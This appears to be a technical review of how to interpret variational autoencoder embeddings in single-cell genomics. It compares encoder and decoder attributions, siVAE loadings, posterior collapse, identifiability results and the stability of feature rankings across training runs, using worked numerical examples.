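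An ordinary VAE uses a fixed vector of weights for each gene in this last step. siVAE computes the weights from the gene's embedding instead. So far, nothing links the first coordinate of the gene embeddings to the first coordinate of the cell embeddings, so the training loss includes a further penalty:

penalty = (γ/2) · Σ_c Σ_f E(X_cf − v_f·z_c)²

Here X_cf is the measured expression and v_f·z_c is the dot product of the two embeddings, without the decoders. For example, a cell at (1, 2) and a gene at (3, 0.5) have a dot product of 4. If the measured value is 5, the penalty at the default weight γ = 0.05 is 0.025. The penalty pushes the embeddings to behave roughly like PCA coordinates and loadings, so a biologist can read v_f as the gene's loadings. Because the penalty's weight is small, the decoders can still fit nonlinear relations.

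The main test used an atlas of 177,376 fetal liver cells of 40 known types. *Interpretable deep generative models for genomics*, an earlier preprint of the work by Choi, Li and Quon, reports keeping the 2,000 most variable genes and sampling 100,000 of the cells. The embedding had only two coordinates. A simple classifier predicted each held-out cell's type from its 80 nearest neighbours in the embedding.

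On this test, siVAE was about as accurate as an ordinary VAE and clearly more accurate than LDVAE and another model with a linear decoder. Setting γ to zero improved accuracy slightly. Raising γ towards 100 moved accuracy smoothly towards that of a fully linear version, so γ controls how much accuracy the user gives up for readable loadings.

### Checking the loadings against the decoder

To check siVAE's loadings, Choi, Li and Quon ran three attribution methods on its decoder: the plain gradient, gradient times input and DeepLIFT. Each method gives a score for every combination of coordinate, gene and cell, but siVAE has one loading per coordinate and gene. To compare the two, they applied PCA to each coordinate's scores and summarized them by the first component's gene weights.

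The median rank correlation between siVAE's loadings and the three attribution methods was 0.73. For DeepLIFT alone it was 0.98. Gene Relevance, which estimates slopes from the embedded cells without using the network, had a correlation of only 0.14 with siVAE's loadings and 0.11 with the attribution methods.

The summary step, which uses PCA, probably works better with DeepLIFT than with the plain gradient. If the decoder is linear and the baseline is zero, DeepLIFT gives gene f the score v_fk·z_ck for coordinate k in cell c. Each gene's score varies across cells in proportion to its loading, so the first principal component recovers the loadings exactly. The plain gradient is v_fk in every cell, so all the values become zero when PCA subtracts the mean.

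The reference attributions also came from siVAE's decoder, which the penalty had pushed towards the dot product of the embeddings. The correlation of 0.98 therefore shows that the loadings describe this decoder well, but not that they would describe the decoder of an ordinary VAE trained on the same cells.

### Why analysts use the encoder as a shortcut

Speed was the main argument for siVAE. Training it on 1.3 million brain cells and 27,998 genes took 2.5 days, about half the time needed to train an ordinary VAE and then run the fastest attribution method. *siVAE* extrapolated the attribution times because the full runs would have taken too long.

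The times are long because a decoder has one output for each gene. Standard software computes gradients backwards, which gives the slopes of only one output with respect to all inputs in each pass, so a decoder needs thousands of passes. Forward computation gives the slopes of all outputs with respect to one embedding coordinate, so its running time grows with the length of the embedding instead. The table shows how the time grew with each. The first column comes from data on 8,000 cells with up to 240,000 features, and the second from the 1.3 million brain cells.

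| Method | Days per 10,000 features | Days per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| siVAE | 0.0027 | 0.0073 |
| Gradient times input, backward | 0.95 | 0.0053 |
| Gradient times input, forward | 0.00053 | 0.18 |
| DeepLIFT | 2.9 | 0.014 |

At these rates, DeepLIFT would need about 70 days for 240,000 features. Choi and colleagues suspect that nobody had reported the problem before because most people who use attribution apply it to classifiers, which have few outputs.

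Earlier researchers suggested running attribution on the encoder to save time, because it has few outputs and needs only one backward pass per embedding coordinate. When Choi and colleagues tried this on siVAE, the encoder's attributions differed substantially from the decoder's. They conclude that analysts should explain the decoder, because it maps the embedding directly to gene expression, while the encoder only approximates the distribution of embeddings that fit a cell.

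The main text of *siVAE* calls the disagreement strong but gives no correlation. It also treats the decoder's attributions as the ground truth, so the comparison can show that the encoder's attributions differ, but not that they are wrong. Simple linear models suggest that some disagreement is normal, even after perfect training.

### Inverting the generator mixes features

The encoder has to work out which embedding could have produced the input, so it approximates the inverse of the generator. Suppose the generator is

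x_1 = z_1 + z_2  and  x_2 = z_2

The only encoder that recovers the embedding exactly is z_1 = x_1 − x_2 and z_2 = x_2. For the input (5, 2), the embedding is (3, 2). With a baseline of zero, the explanations of z_1 are:

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of z_1 to the input, through the encoder | 5 | −2 |
| Contribution of z_1 to the output, through the generator | 3 | 0 |

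The encoder's attribution for z_1 gives the second feature a large score, even though z_1 never affects that feature. The encoder's and generator's attributions are both correct. Suppose the features are genes, z_1 is an immune response and z_2 is cell size. The first gene depends on both, and the second depends only on size. To measure the immune response, the encoder has to subtract the effect of size from the first gene, and it gets the size from the second. A biologist who reads the encoder's scores as a list of immune genes would wrongly include the second gene.

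PCA avoids the problem because its loadings are perpendicular and have length 1. The inverse of a matrix of such loadings is its transpose, so the weight of feature i in computing coordinate j equals the loading of coordinate j on feature i. In the example, the loadings are (1, 0) for z_1 and (1, 1) for z_2, which are not perpendicular. A VAE's generator can have loadings like these, and if it is nonlinear, the angles between them can also change from one embedding to another.

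### Noisy and duplicate features

A disagreement can arise even with a single coordinate. Let two genes both equal z plus noise, so that their loadings are (1, 1). Let z have a standard normal prior, and let the noise have variance 0.1 in the first gene and 1 in the second. The best estimate of z weights each gene by its loading divided by its noise variance:

z = (10·x_1 + 1·x_2) / (1 + 10 + 1) = 0.83·x_1 + 0.08·x_2

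The 1 at the start of the denominator comes from the prior, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The coordinate drives both genes equally, but the encoder uses the first gene ten times as much because that gene is measured with less noise. If both genes have the value 1, their scores are 0.83 and 0.08.

The encoder's weights also depend on which other genes are in the data. If a third gene has the same loading and noise variance as the first, the weights become 10/22, 1/22 and 10/22, or about 0.45, 0.05 and 0.45. The first gene's score has almost halved, although its relation to the coordinate has not changed. The generator's loadings remain 1 for all three genes. A gene can therefore drop down the encoder's ranking because the encoder divides weight among similar genes, and genes in large co-expressed groups may have low individual scores for this reason.

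Both effects appear in the formula for any linear generator with loading matrix W and independent noise variances on the diagonal of a matrix S. With a standard normal prior and data centred on zero, the best encoder is

z = (I + WᵀS⁻¹W)⁻¹ · WᵀS⁻¹ · x

The factor WᵀS⁻¹ multiplies each feature by its loading and divides it by its noise. The inverse in front separates coordinates with overlapping loadings and shrinks the estimates towards zero. When all features have equal noise and the coordinates' loading vectors are perpendicular, each coordinate's encoder weights are proportional to its loadings, so the two explanations rank the features in the same order.

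The decoder in *siVAE* predicts one noise variance for each cell and uses it for all genes, so unequal noise of the kind in the example can't explain the disagreement there. The more likely causes are overlapping coordinates, the decoder's nonlinearity and encoder errors.

If a linear VAE with one coordinate assumes that the two noisy genes above have equal noise, its best loadings lie along the first principal component, in the proportion 0.54 to 0.84. The encoder and generator then agree, but both give more weight to the noisier gene because the model fits some of that gene's noise as signal. Agreement between the two explanations therefore doesn't prove that either describes the biology.

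### Filters and patterns

The same problem is familiar from linear models of brain recordings, where each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of sources. A filter is the set of weights that extracts one source from the electrodes, and a pattern is how strongly that source appears at each electrode. A filter can give a large weight to an electrode that picks up nothing from the source, because subtracting that electrode's signal removes interference from other sources. In a VAE, the encoder corresponds to the filter and the generator to the pattern.

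For a linear encoder, the conversion from filters to patterns is

P = Σ_x · V · Σ_z⁻¹

where each column of V holds the encoder's weights for one coordinate, Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the data and Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the computed coordinates. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to

P_ij = covariance of x_i and z_j / variance of z_j

which is the slope of a regression of feature i on coordinate j.

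In the example with cell size, let z_1 and z_2 be independent, each with variance 1. The first gene then has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The filter for z_1 is (1, −1), so the pattern is (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), which matches the generator. For the two noisy genes, the filter (0.83, 0.08) gives the pattern (1.09, 1.09). Its values are equal, as they should be, and slightly above 1 because the prior has shrunk the computed coordinate.

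The conversion makes the score that Zou and colleagues used for chronic itch look more reasonable. The correlation part of the score can favour genes that the encoder barely uses. This is a fault in an explanation of the encoder, but a pattern should include such genes.

With a nonlinear generator, the formula gives only an average, which can hide an effect just as averaging the Jacobian does. For x̂ = (2z_1, z_1·z_2), the second output has zero covariance with z_1 when the coordinates are independent and standard normal, although it depends on z_1. The analyst can also examine a VAE's generator directly, so the conversion is more useful there as a check. If the converted encoder weights match the generator's average loadings up to scale, the explanations disagree because the encoder inverts the generator. If they don't match, the encoder may be a poor inverse.

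### Errors and delays in the encoder

The VAE's loss for one input, given in the first section, can also be written as

L(x) = −log p(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

where p(x) is the probability of the input under the generator and p(z|x) is the exact distribution of embeddings that could have produced it. The divergence is the encoder's approximation error. It has two sources: the encoder can output only distributions of a simple form, and it has to use the same weights for every input.

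The cell size example illustrates the first source. If both genes have a noise variance of 0.1, the exact distribution has variances of 0.16 for z_1 and 0.08 for z_2, with a correlation of −0.66 between them because a higher z_1 can make up for a lower z_2. An ordinary VAE encoder treats the coordinates as independent, so the closest distribution it can output has the correct means but variances of only 0.09 and 0.05, with a divergence of 0.28 from the exact distribution. This would not affect attributions of the means, but an attribution of σ_j would explain a spread that is too small.

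Joint training can adapt the generator to this limitation. The shared loss includes the divergence, which training can reduce by changing the loadings. In the linear case with equal noise, the divergence disappears when the loadings are perpendicular. Training may therefore produce a generator that fits the data slightly worse but has embeddings the encoder can represent. The generator's own explanation then partly reflects the encoder's limits.

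The second source of error matters most for unusual inputs. An encoder trained on few examples of a rare cell type may map such a cell to an embedding from which the generator reconstructs it badly. An analyst can detect this by holding the generator fixed and adjusting the mean and spread directly to lower the loss, starting from the encoder's output for that cell. If the embedding moves far, an attribution of μ_j(x) explains a position that represents the cell poorly.

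The encoder can also lag behind the generator during training. In the one-feature example from the first section, the encoder is z = a·x, the generator is x̂ = b·z, and the best encoder has a = 1/b. Suppose a and b are both 1, and an update raises b to 2, so the best value of a falls to 0.5. At x = 1, the slope of the squared error in a is 4, so a step of 0.05 times the slope lowers a only to 0.8. An attribution at this point explains z = 0.8·x, while the generator would reconstruct x exactly from z = 0.5·x.

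The encoder's lag behind the generator shrinks as training converges, but researchers often stop training early to avoid overfitting. Updating the encoder several times for each generator update reduces the lag but slows training. Freezing one of the two parts eliminates the lag because the other no longer has to adapt to a changing model.

### Heat maps of collapsed coordinates

A long delay early in training can contribute to posterior collapse. While the encoder's output is still uninformative, the generator learns to predict the data without it. The reconstruction error then barely depends on the encoder's output, and minimizing the divergence from the prior pushes that output towards μ_j = 0 and σ_j = 1 for every input.

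Collapse can also be the best solution. In a linear VAE with a fixed noise variance s, the best squared loading for a direction along which the data have variance λ is λ − s if λ is larger than s, and zero otherwise. If s = 1, the best solution uses no coordinate for a gene scaled to variance 1 and unrelated to all others. Two perfectly correlated genes, scaled the same way, have a variance of 2 along their shared direction, so the same model would keep a coordinate for them.

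*siVAE* reports a similar effect for genes. In simulated data with 50 unconnected genes and five groups of 50 correlated genes, the unconnected genes lay near the origin of the gene embedding, so their loadings were near zero. Genes near the origin also had higher reconstruction errors. A small loading may therefore mean only that the embedding lacks the capacity to represent the gene, whose expression could still vary widely between cells.

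A collapsed coordinate rarely has weights of exactly zero, and this makes its heat map misleading. Compare two coordinates at the input (4, 2), with a baseline of zero:

| | Active coordinate | Collapsed coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | x_1 − x_2 | 0.001·(x_1 − x_2) |
| Spread | 0.1 | 1 |
| Scores | 4, −2 | 0.004, −0.002 |
| Scores, rescaled to a maximum of 1 | 1, −0.5 | 1, −0.5 |
| Divergence from the prior | 3.8 | 0.000002 |

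Plotting software often rescales each map to use the full range of colours, which makes the two maps look the same. The noise in the second coordinate is 500 times as large as its mean, so the generator can learn almost nothing from it.

Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a coordinate that may be of this kind. They trained VAEs with six coordinates on the simple shapes of dSprites and, for each image, drew the maps of all six on a common scale. The sixth coordinate looked inactive, but they point out that it might still respond to the same parts of the image as the others, with scores too small to see. Because correlation ignores scale, its map could correlate strongly with that of an active coordinate.

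They also measured how each pixel's scores are distributed over the coordinates, using the entropy −Σ_j p_j·log p_j, where p_j is coordinate j's share of the pixel's absolute scores. The entropy is zero when one coordinate has the entire total and highest when the shares are equal. They trained models with different values of β, a setting that strengthens disentanglement. The entropy fell as β rose, with a rank correlation of −0.56 on MNIST and −0.76 on dSprites. They conclude that disentanglement concentrates the scores on fewer coordinates.

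Collapse could produce the same result. In a β-VAE, one of the two types they trained, β multiplies the divergence from the prior, which increases the penalty for using any coordinate. If three coordinates share a pixel equally, the entropy is log 3, or 1.10. If one collapses and the other two stay as they were, the entropy falls to log 2, or 0.69, although neither remaining coordinate has become more specialised. Reporting each coordinate's average divergence next to its map would help distinguish the two explanations.

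### Encoders trained for different tasks

The training task also affects the encoder's explanation. For example, when two features both equal z exactly, the generator is x̂ = (z, z). If the task is plain reconstruction without a divergence term, any encoder whose two weights sum to 1 is perfect, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the task is instead to remove noise of variance ⅓ added to both inputs, the best weights for a standard normal z are 3/7 each, because averaging the two features cancels some of the noise. The encoder's attributions can therefore change while the generator, and so the coordinate's effect on the output, stays the same.

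Crabbé and van der Schaar's comparison of MNIST encoders shows how large the differences can be. The denoising autoencoder received images with added noise of variance ⅓, and the inpainting autoencoder received images with about a fifth of the pixels hidden. The table gives the average correlation between the encoders' label-free maps over five runs.

| | Reconstruction | Denoising | Inpainting |
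|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.39 | | |
| Inpainting | 0.31 | 0.32 | |
| Classification | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The reconstruction encoder's maps were more similar to the classifier's than to either of the other autoencoders' maps. Training with a generator therefore did not make the encoders use the image in the same way. In the examples shown, the denoising encoder relied on small connected areas, while the classifier relied on a few isolated pixels.

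The average similarity between two tasks varied little across the five training runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.02. But the researchers did not compare encoders trained for the same task. If two such encoders also correlated at about 0.4, the task would explain none of the difference. The example with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) shows that this can happen when features are redundant, as neighbouring pixels of a handwritten digit usually are.

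Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared which training images each encoder placed closest to a test image. The autoencoders' results correlated more strongly with each other (0.10 to 0.12) than with the classifier's (0.06 to 0.07), though all of these correlations are weak. This is probably because the classifier groups images by a label that isn't used to train the autoencoders.

### Two explanations for two questions

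Arguably, neither explanation is wrong, because the encoder explanation describes how the input got its embedding and the generator explanation describes how the embedding affects the output. If so, *siVAE*'s conclusion that interpreting the encoder is inappropriate holds for anyone who wants loadings but is too broad as a general rule.

Some practical questions require the encoder. In the example with cell size, if a faulty measurement raises the second gene by 1, z_1 falls by 1 and the cell seems to have a weaker immune response. The generator's explanation does not show this, because z_1 has no effect on the second gene. Similarly, a laboratory that can measure only one of the two noisy genes should choose the first because its encoder weight is 0.83, even though both genes have the same loading.

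Biologists who ask for the top genes of a coordinate usually want to know which genes take part in the same process. The generator is a better guide than the encoder, which leaves out noisy or redundant genes and includes genes it uses only for corrections. However, the generator's loadings only describe patterns in the data, and genes can vary together without taking part in the same process.

The response also assumes that the encoder is a reasonable inverse of the generator. If the encoder has lagged behind the generator in training or made a large error, its attribution still explains the value it computed, but the generator would not reproduce the input from that value. When a coordinate has collapsed, there is little to explain in either the encoder or the generator.

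The two explanations are most likely to confuse readers when one analysis combines them. *PAUSE* does this by ranking coordinates through the decoder and finding their genes through the encoder. A coordinate could rank high because it affects some genes, while other genes top its list. In the pathway version of the model, all these genes would at least belong to the same pathway.

In the T-cell example of Janizek and colleagues, the first coordinate of the receptor-signalling module rose with *PTPRC* and fell with *PTPN22*. The two genes may have opposite relations to the process that the coordinate represents, or the encoder may be subtracting one gene from the other to remove an influence that they share, as in z_1 = x_1 − x_2. Attributing the reconstructed expression of both genes to the coordinate would help to decide between these explanations. Raising the coordinate should lower *PTPN22*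 if the first is right, and leave *PTPN22* almost unchanged if the second is.

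## Why the same coordinate can mean different things in different training runs

Encoder and generator explanations describe a single trained model. If a biologist trains the same VAE again from different random starting weights, coordinate 7 may respond to different genes, even if the new model fits the data equally well. This can happen because several embeddings often score equally well on the training objective for the same data. Statisticians call an embedding identifiable if the data and objective determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs.

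### Rotating the running example

The encoder z = x maps the input (3, 4) to the embedding (3, 4), and the generator x̂ = z returns the input. Now suppose training had produced an encoder that rotates the embedding by 45 degrees:

z_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/√2  and  z_2 = (x_2 − x_1)/√2

The embedding of the same input is then (7/√2, 1/√2), or (4.95, 0.71). A generator trained with this encoder can undo the rotation:

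x̂_1 = (z_1 − z_2)/√2  and  x̂_2 = (z_1 + z_2)/√2

This gives (4.95 − 0.71)/1.41 = 3 and (4.95 + 0.71)/1.41 = 4, so the reconstruction is still exact. The distribution of newly generated data also stays the same, because the standard normal prior is the same in every direction and rotating embeddings drawn from it doesn't change their distribution.

The attributions of the coordinates do change. With a baseline of zero, they are:

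| Target | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| z_1 | 3, 0 | 2.12, 2.83 |
| z_2 | 0, 4 | −2.12, 2.83 |
| Label-free | 9, 16 | 9, 16 |

Before the rotation, z_1 depended only on the first feature. Afterwards it depends on both, and the second has the higher score. The label-free scores, which weight each coordinate's scores by its value at the input, stay the same:

first feature: 4.95·2.12 + 0.71·(−2.12) = 10.5 − 1.5 = 9

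second feature: 4.95·2.83 + 0.71·2.83 = 14 + 2 = 16

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that this holds for every orthogonal transformation T, which means any rotation, reflection or reordering of the coordinates. Such transformations preserve dot products, so

T f(x) · T f(u) = f(x) · f(u)

The label-free target is therefore the same function before and after the transformation, and an attribution method applied to it returns the same scores.

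The label-free scores do change if the encoder rescales a coordinate, as shown earlier, or shifts it, even though a generator can undo either change. If the encoder adds 1 to z_1, the embedding becomes (4, 4) and the scores become 12 and 16. A VAE's loss discourages both changes because the prior has a fixed centre and scale. An ordinary autoencoder has no prior, so its label-free scores are harder to compare across runs.

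### An impossibility theorem

Rotations are only a small part of the ambiguity. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, consider any embedding with more than one coordinate whose prior treats the coordinates as independent, so that p(z) is the product of the separate densities p(z_i). They prove that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

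- f(z) has the same distribution as z
- ∂f_i/∂z_j is nonzero almost everywhere for every i and j, so changing any one coordinate of z changes every coordinate of f(z)

Suppose a training method finds an embedding in which each coordinate matches one true factor of the data. Call these factors z, and let f be an invertible function that mixes them. A second generative model could start from f(z), undo f and then generate exactly the same data. Each coordinate of the learned embedding would then be a mixture of the second model's factors. The method has only the data, so it can't determine which model produced them.

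The problem also arises with priors that lack rotational symmetry. For example, if the coordinates are uniform between 0 and 1, one can convert each to a standard normal variable, rotate, and convert back.

The function f can also change the label-free score. With a standard normal prior, f could rotate each embedding by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin. This preserves the distances, so the distribution stays the same and the generator can undo the rotation. If embeddings at distance 5 turn by 90 degrees, (3, 4) moves to (−4, 3). With Integrated Gradients and a zero baseline, its label-free scores change from (9, 16) to about (1.4, 23.6), though their sum remains 25.

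The theorem applies when nothing restricts the generative model or the data. Locatello and colleagues stress that it doesn't make disentanglement impossible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit. But the researcher has to build assumptions about this structure into the model, and those assumptions have to hold for the data.

One study compared existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors. It used six variants of the VAE, six strengths of each variant's penalty and 50 random seeds (a seed fixes the starting weights and other random choices in training). On average, the choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. The researchers found no reliable way to recognise a good run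 without labels.

Locatello and colleagues also found that stronger penalties generally made the sampled coordinates less correlated but their means more correlated. An analyst who attributes μ_j is explaining a mean, so the training penalty may not have separated the quantities in her maps.

### Why a VAE still favours certain axes

A standard VAE's embedding can't rotate as freely as the theorem suggests. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves that rotating the embedding leaves the ideal objective unchanged if the encoder's distribution can rotate with it. But the standard encoder treats the coordinates as independent, so it usually can't represent the rotated distribution when their spreads differ.

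Their example is the generator

x̂ = (4z_1 + z_2, −3z_1 + z_2, 5z_1 − z_2)

The noise in the sampled embedding increases the expected squared error by

(16 + 9 + 25)·σ_1² + (1 + 1 + 1)·σ_2² = 50σ_1² + 3σ_2²

The encoder could reduce this error by making both spreads smaller, but this would increase the divergence from the prior. For small spreads, keeping the divergence constant means keeping the product σ_1·σ_2 constant. The lowest possible error is then 2·√(50·3) ≈ 24.5 times that product, which the encoder reaches by making z_1 much more precise than z_2.

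If the encoder rotates the embedding by 45 degrees and the generator undoes the rotation, the reconstruction from the means stays the same, but the error from the noise becomes 30.5σ_1² + 22.5σ_2². Its minimum is 2·√(30.5·22.5) = 52.4, more than twice the minimum without the rotation. The best rotation makes the loadings of the two coordinates perpendicular, as in PCA, and lowers the minimum to 23.2. With a nonlinear generator, the same argument applies to the columns of the Jacobian at each embedding.

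The proof assumes that every coordinate either has collapsed or has a small spread. Rolínek and colleagues found that this approximation held for more than 90% of the training time in all their tests. They also trained β-VAEs whose encoders could output correlations, which should remove the preference for particular axes. The table gives average disentanglement scores, where 1 is best.

| Data | Usual β-VAE | β-VAE with correlations | Ordinary autoencoder |
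|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Synthetic, linear | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The usual encoder did best on all three, which supports the explanation. However, the preference disappears in the running example, where the generator x̂ = z has perpendicular loadings of equal length and the noise adds σ_1² + σ_2² to the loss at every angle. The loss is therefore the same whether the attribution for z_1 is (3, 0) or (2.12, 2.83).

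The favoured axes also depend on how strongly each coordinate affects the output, so they need not correspond to anything a person would name. The models Locatello and colleagues trained used the same kind of encoder, but how disentangled they were depended heavily on the random seed.

### Extra information that restores identifiability

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that a VAE can be identifiable if the training data include another variable u for each input, such as a class label or the time of a measurement. Their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, replaces the single prior p(z) with a separate prior p(z|u) for each value of u. The main conditions are:

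- within each group (the inputs that share a value of u), the coordinates are independent, and each follows a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution
- different embeddings always give different noise-free outputs
- the priors differ enough between groups

If an embedding has n coordinates and k parameters per coordinate vary with u, the last condition requires at least nk + 1 groups, whose parameters must vary in nk independent directions. For example, an embedding with ten coordinates whose means and variances both vary needs at least 21 groups.

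Under these conditions, the coordinates of two models that fit the data equally well can still differ by a separate transformation of each coordinate followed by a linear mixing. If at least two parameters vary and the functions are smooth enough, the mixing only reorders the coordinates. The separate transformations remain, so scores can differ in size between runs, but a feature that has no effect on a coordinate in one run will have no effect on the matching coordinate in another.

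Differences in variance between groups can rule out a rotation of the coordinates. Suppose both coordinates have variance 1 in the first group, and variances 1 and 9 in the second. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives them a covariance of (9 − 1)/2 = 4 in the second group. They are no longer independent there, so the model rules out the rotation. If only the means differed between groups, the rotated coordinates would still be independent.

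Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the linear mixing cannot be resolved in this exceptional case. The case matters in biology because *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes an iVAE with such priors, which are normal distributions with a different mean for each group and the same variance. A biologist who interprets its coordinates individually has no guarantee that another training run would give the same ones.

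In a simulation with five coordinates, 40 groups and 1,000 samples per group, the iVAE's coordinates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement did much worse. The simulated data satisfied the theorem's assumptions, which is hard to confirm for real data. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists what the theory requires of training: unlimited data, a flexible enough generator, an encoder that can represent the exact distribution of embeddings, and an optimiser that finds the best solution.

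Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew their claim for discrete data after finding an error in the proof. Gene expression often comes as counts, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) gives a result for binary data when the generator applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the coordinates. As the number of features grows, the data determine the weights up to a rotation, even if the model also learns the prior. The unknown rotation affects the maps of single coordinates but not the label-free scores.

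Other recent results use different kinds of grouping. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) uses information about which recordings come from the same physical system. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) uses data from experimental interventions. According to the paper, if one of its assumptions fails, the model can still be trained and make predictions, but the guarantee no longer applies. Good predictions therefore don't prove that the coordinates are right. A collapsed coordinate is a clearer warning sign, because an identifiable embedding cannot collapse, according to a proof cited in Clapham's *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (2026).

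### Do disentangled coordinates have separate maps?

If disentanglement gave each coordinate its own factor, an analyst might hope to recognise that factor from the coordinate's map in every run. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether stronger disentanglement makes the maps more distinct. They used β-VAEs and TC-VAEs (which penalise dependence between the coordinates) with β set to 1, 5 and 10. On each dataset, they trained 20 models for each combination of type and β, giving 120 models with three coordinates each on MNIST and 120 with six each on dSprites.

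For every coordinate, they attributed the mean μ_j to the pixels with Gradient SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients, using a black image as the baseline. They then correlated the scores of each pair of coordinates across pixels and test images, and averaged these correlations for each model. If stronger disentanglement separated the attribution maps, this average should fall as β rises. It fell only slightly on MNIST (rank correlation with β of ρ = −.15) and rose on dSprites (ρ = .43).

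If each calculation included all 120 models, the MNIST result of −.15 is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero and could be due to chance. The dSprites result is much harder to attribute to chance. It is also compatible with the fall in entropy described earlier, because the entropies stayed close to their maximum, which means several coordinates still responded to most pixels.

The average uses signed scores, so it depends on the arbitrary signs of the coordinates. If each pair among three maps correlates at 0.5, the average is 0.5. Negating one coordinate reverses two of the three correlations and changes the average to −0.17. Using absolute correlations would have avoided this source of noise.

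Crabbé and van der Schaar also examined the maps of the model with the lowest average correlation on each dataset. On MNIST, one coordinate responded to one image but not to a similar one. On dSprites, a coordinate responded to the inside of a square in one image and only to the edges of a square in another. Even in these models, several coordinates often highlighted the same part of the image.

Attribution maps can overlap even when disentanglement has succeeded. Suppose a bar has its left edge at L = 2 and its right edge at R = 6. Its position is (L + R)/2 = 4 and its size is R − L = 4. With a baseline of zero, the edges contribute 1 and 3 to the position, and −2 and 6 to the size. Position and size can vary independently, but any encoder that measures them must find both edges, so its maps for the two factors would both highlight the edge pixels.

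Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that disentanglement may be the wrong approach for identifying coordinates from their maps. An analyst can tell position and size apart more easily by traversing each coordinate.

### How much rankings change between runs

Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, measured how stable attributions are when the same network is trained repeatedly. Multi-omics data combine several kinds of molecular measurement on the same samples. The two datasets came from human lung cells, some infected with influenza:

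| | Two-class data | Four-class data |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 60 | 115 |
| Proteins | 2,146 | 2,522 |
| Lipids | 241 | 251 |
| Metabolites | 120 | 76 |
| Prediction | infected or not | uninfected or one of three virus strains |

A separate network compressed each kind of molecule into a short vector. The model then averaged or joined the vectors to predict the infection. The researchers ranked the molecules by their average absolute DeepSHAP scores.

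In the main stability test, each configuration was trained ten times, with only the starting weights and the dropout differing between runs. Of the 351 molecules, the eight with the best average ranks mostly stayed in the upper part of the list, but their ranks in individual runs varied from the top 1% to the middle. Some molecules with poor average ranks occasionally came near the top. A biologist who had trained the network only once could have selected one of these as a marker of infection.

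One possible explanation is that the network replaces a molecule with another from the same biological process. To test this, Claborne and colleagues looked for processes that were overrepresented among the high-ranked molecules of each run. The top ten processes also tended to differ between runs, so substitution within a process cannot be the whole explanation.

As the researchers added irrelevant, random features to the metabolite data, the rankings of the real molecules agreed less and less with the original ones. When the protein network started with 128 units per layer, adjusting the layer sizes to the number of inputs made the rankings more stable but the predictions worse. When it started with 512 units per layer, the adjustment made the rankings less stable.

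The top-ranked molecules were still useful for classification, even though the rankings were unstable. With the top 10% of molecules, a random forest, which is a simpler kind of classifier, reached an average AUC between 0.98 and 1.00 on the two-class data, compared with 1.00 for all molecules. On the four-class data it reached 0.70 to 0.73, compared with 0.70. These results don't show how much the ranking helped, because the top 10% wasn't compared with a random 10%. With thousands of molecules and an easy two-class task, many different subsets may predict infection equally well.

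These networks are classifiers with no generator, so attributions may be more or less stable in VAEs. A classifier's target, such as the probability of infection, means the same thing in every run, whereas a VAE's coordinate may not. A VAE's attributions can therefore change because the coordinate itself has changed, as well as because the encoder relies on different features. But a VAE has to reconstruct all the features, which may leave its encoder less freedom than a classifier that needs only a few good predictors.

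The experiment with random features is somewhat relevant to VAEs, because Claborne and colleagues repeated it with a model whose encoders output probability distributions, and agreement fell there too. That model was also trained to predict a label. They recommend training several times and checking the spread of each feature's rank before calling it important, advice that applies to any of these networks.

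### Comparing explanations across runs

None of these experiments compared the attributions of matching coordinates across training runs of a VAE. An analyst who wants to do so has three options.

The simplest remedy is to use a score that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, such as the label-free score. This works when embeddings from different runs differ by rotation, reordering or changes of sign, but not when they differ by a nonlinear transformation. The score also can't show what any single coordinate represents, or correct for encoders that compute the same embedding from different features, which is possible when features are redundant.

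A second option keeps more detail by explaining groups of coordinates. In PCA, two equal eigenvalues leave the axes undetermined but still determine the plane that contains them. Similarly, *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) first establishes which subspace of the embedding the data determine, and then uses differences between groups of data to separate the coordinates within it. If the second step isn't possible, the analyst can still apply the label-free target to the subspace alone:

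g_S(u) = Σ_{j in S} f_j(x)·f_j(u)

where S is the set of coordinates that span it. Suppose the running example has a third feature and a third coordinate, z_3 = x_3, and the input is (3, 4, 2). The scores for the plane of z_1 and z_2 are (9, 16, 0), and no rotation within that plane changes them. The third coordinate keeps its own map, (0, 0, 2). If another run mixes z_3 with the other two, however, the plane is different and its scores are no longer comparable.

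The third option is to align the coordinates before comparing their maps. In their simulations, Khemakhem and colleagues match learned coordinates to the true ones by computing the correlation of every learned coordinate with every true one, then choosing the one-to-one matching with the highest total. An analyst with two trained VAEs can encode the same samples with both, match the coordinates in this way, and reverse the sign of one coordinate in any negatively correlated pair.

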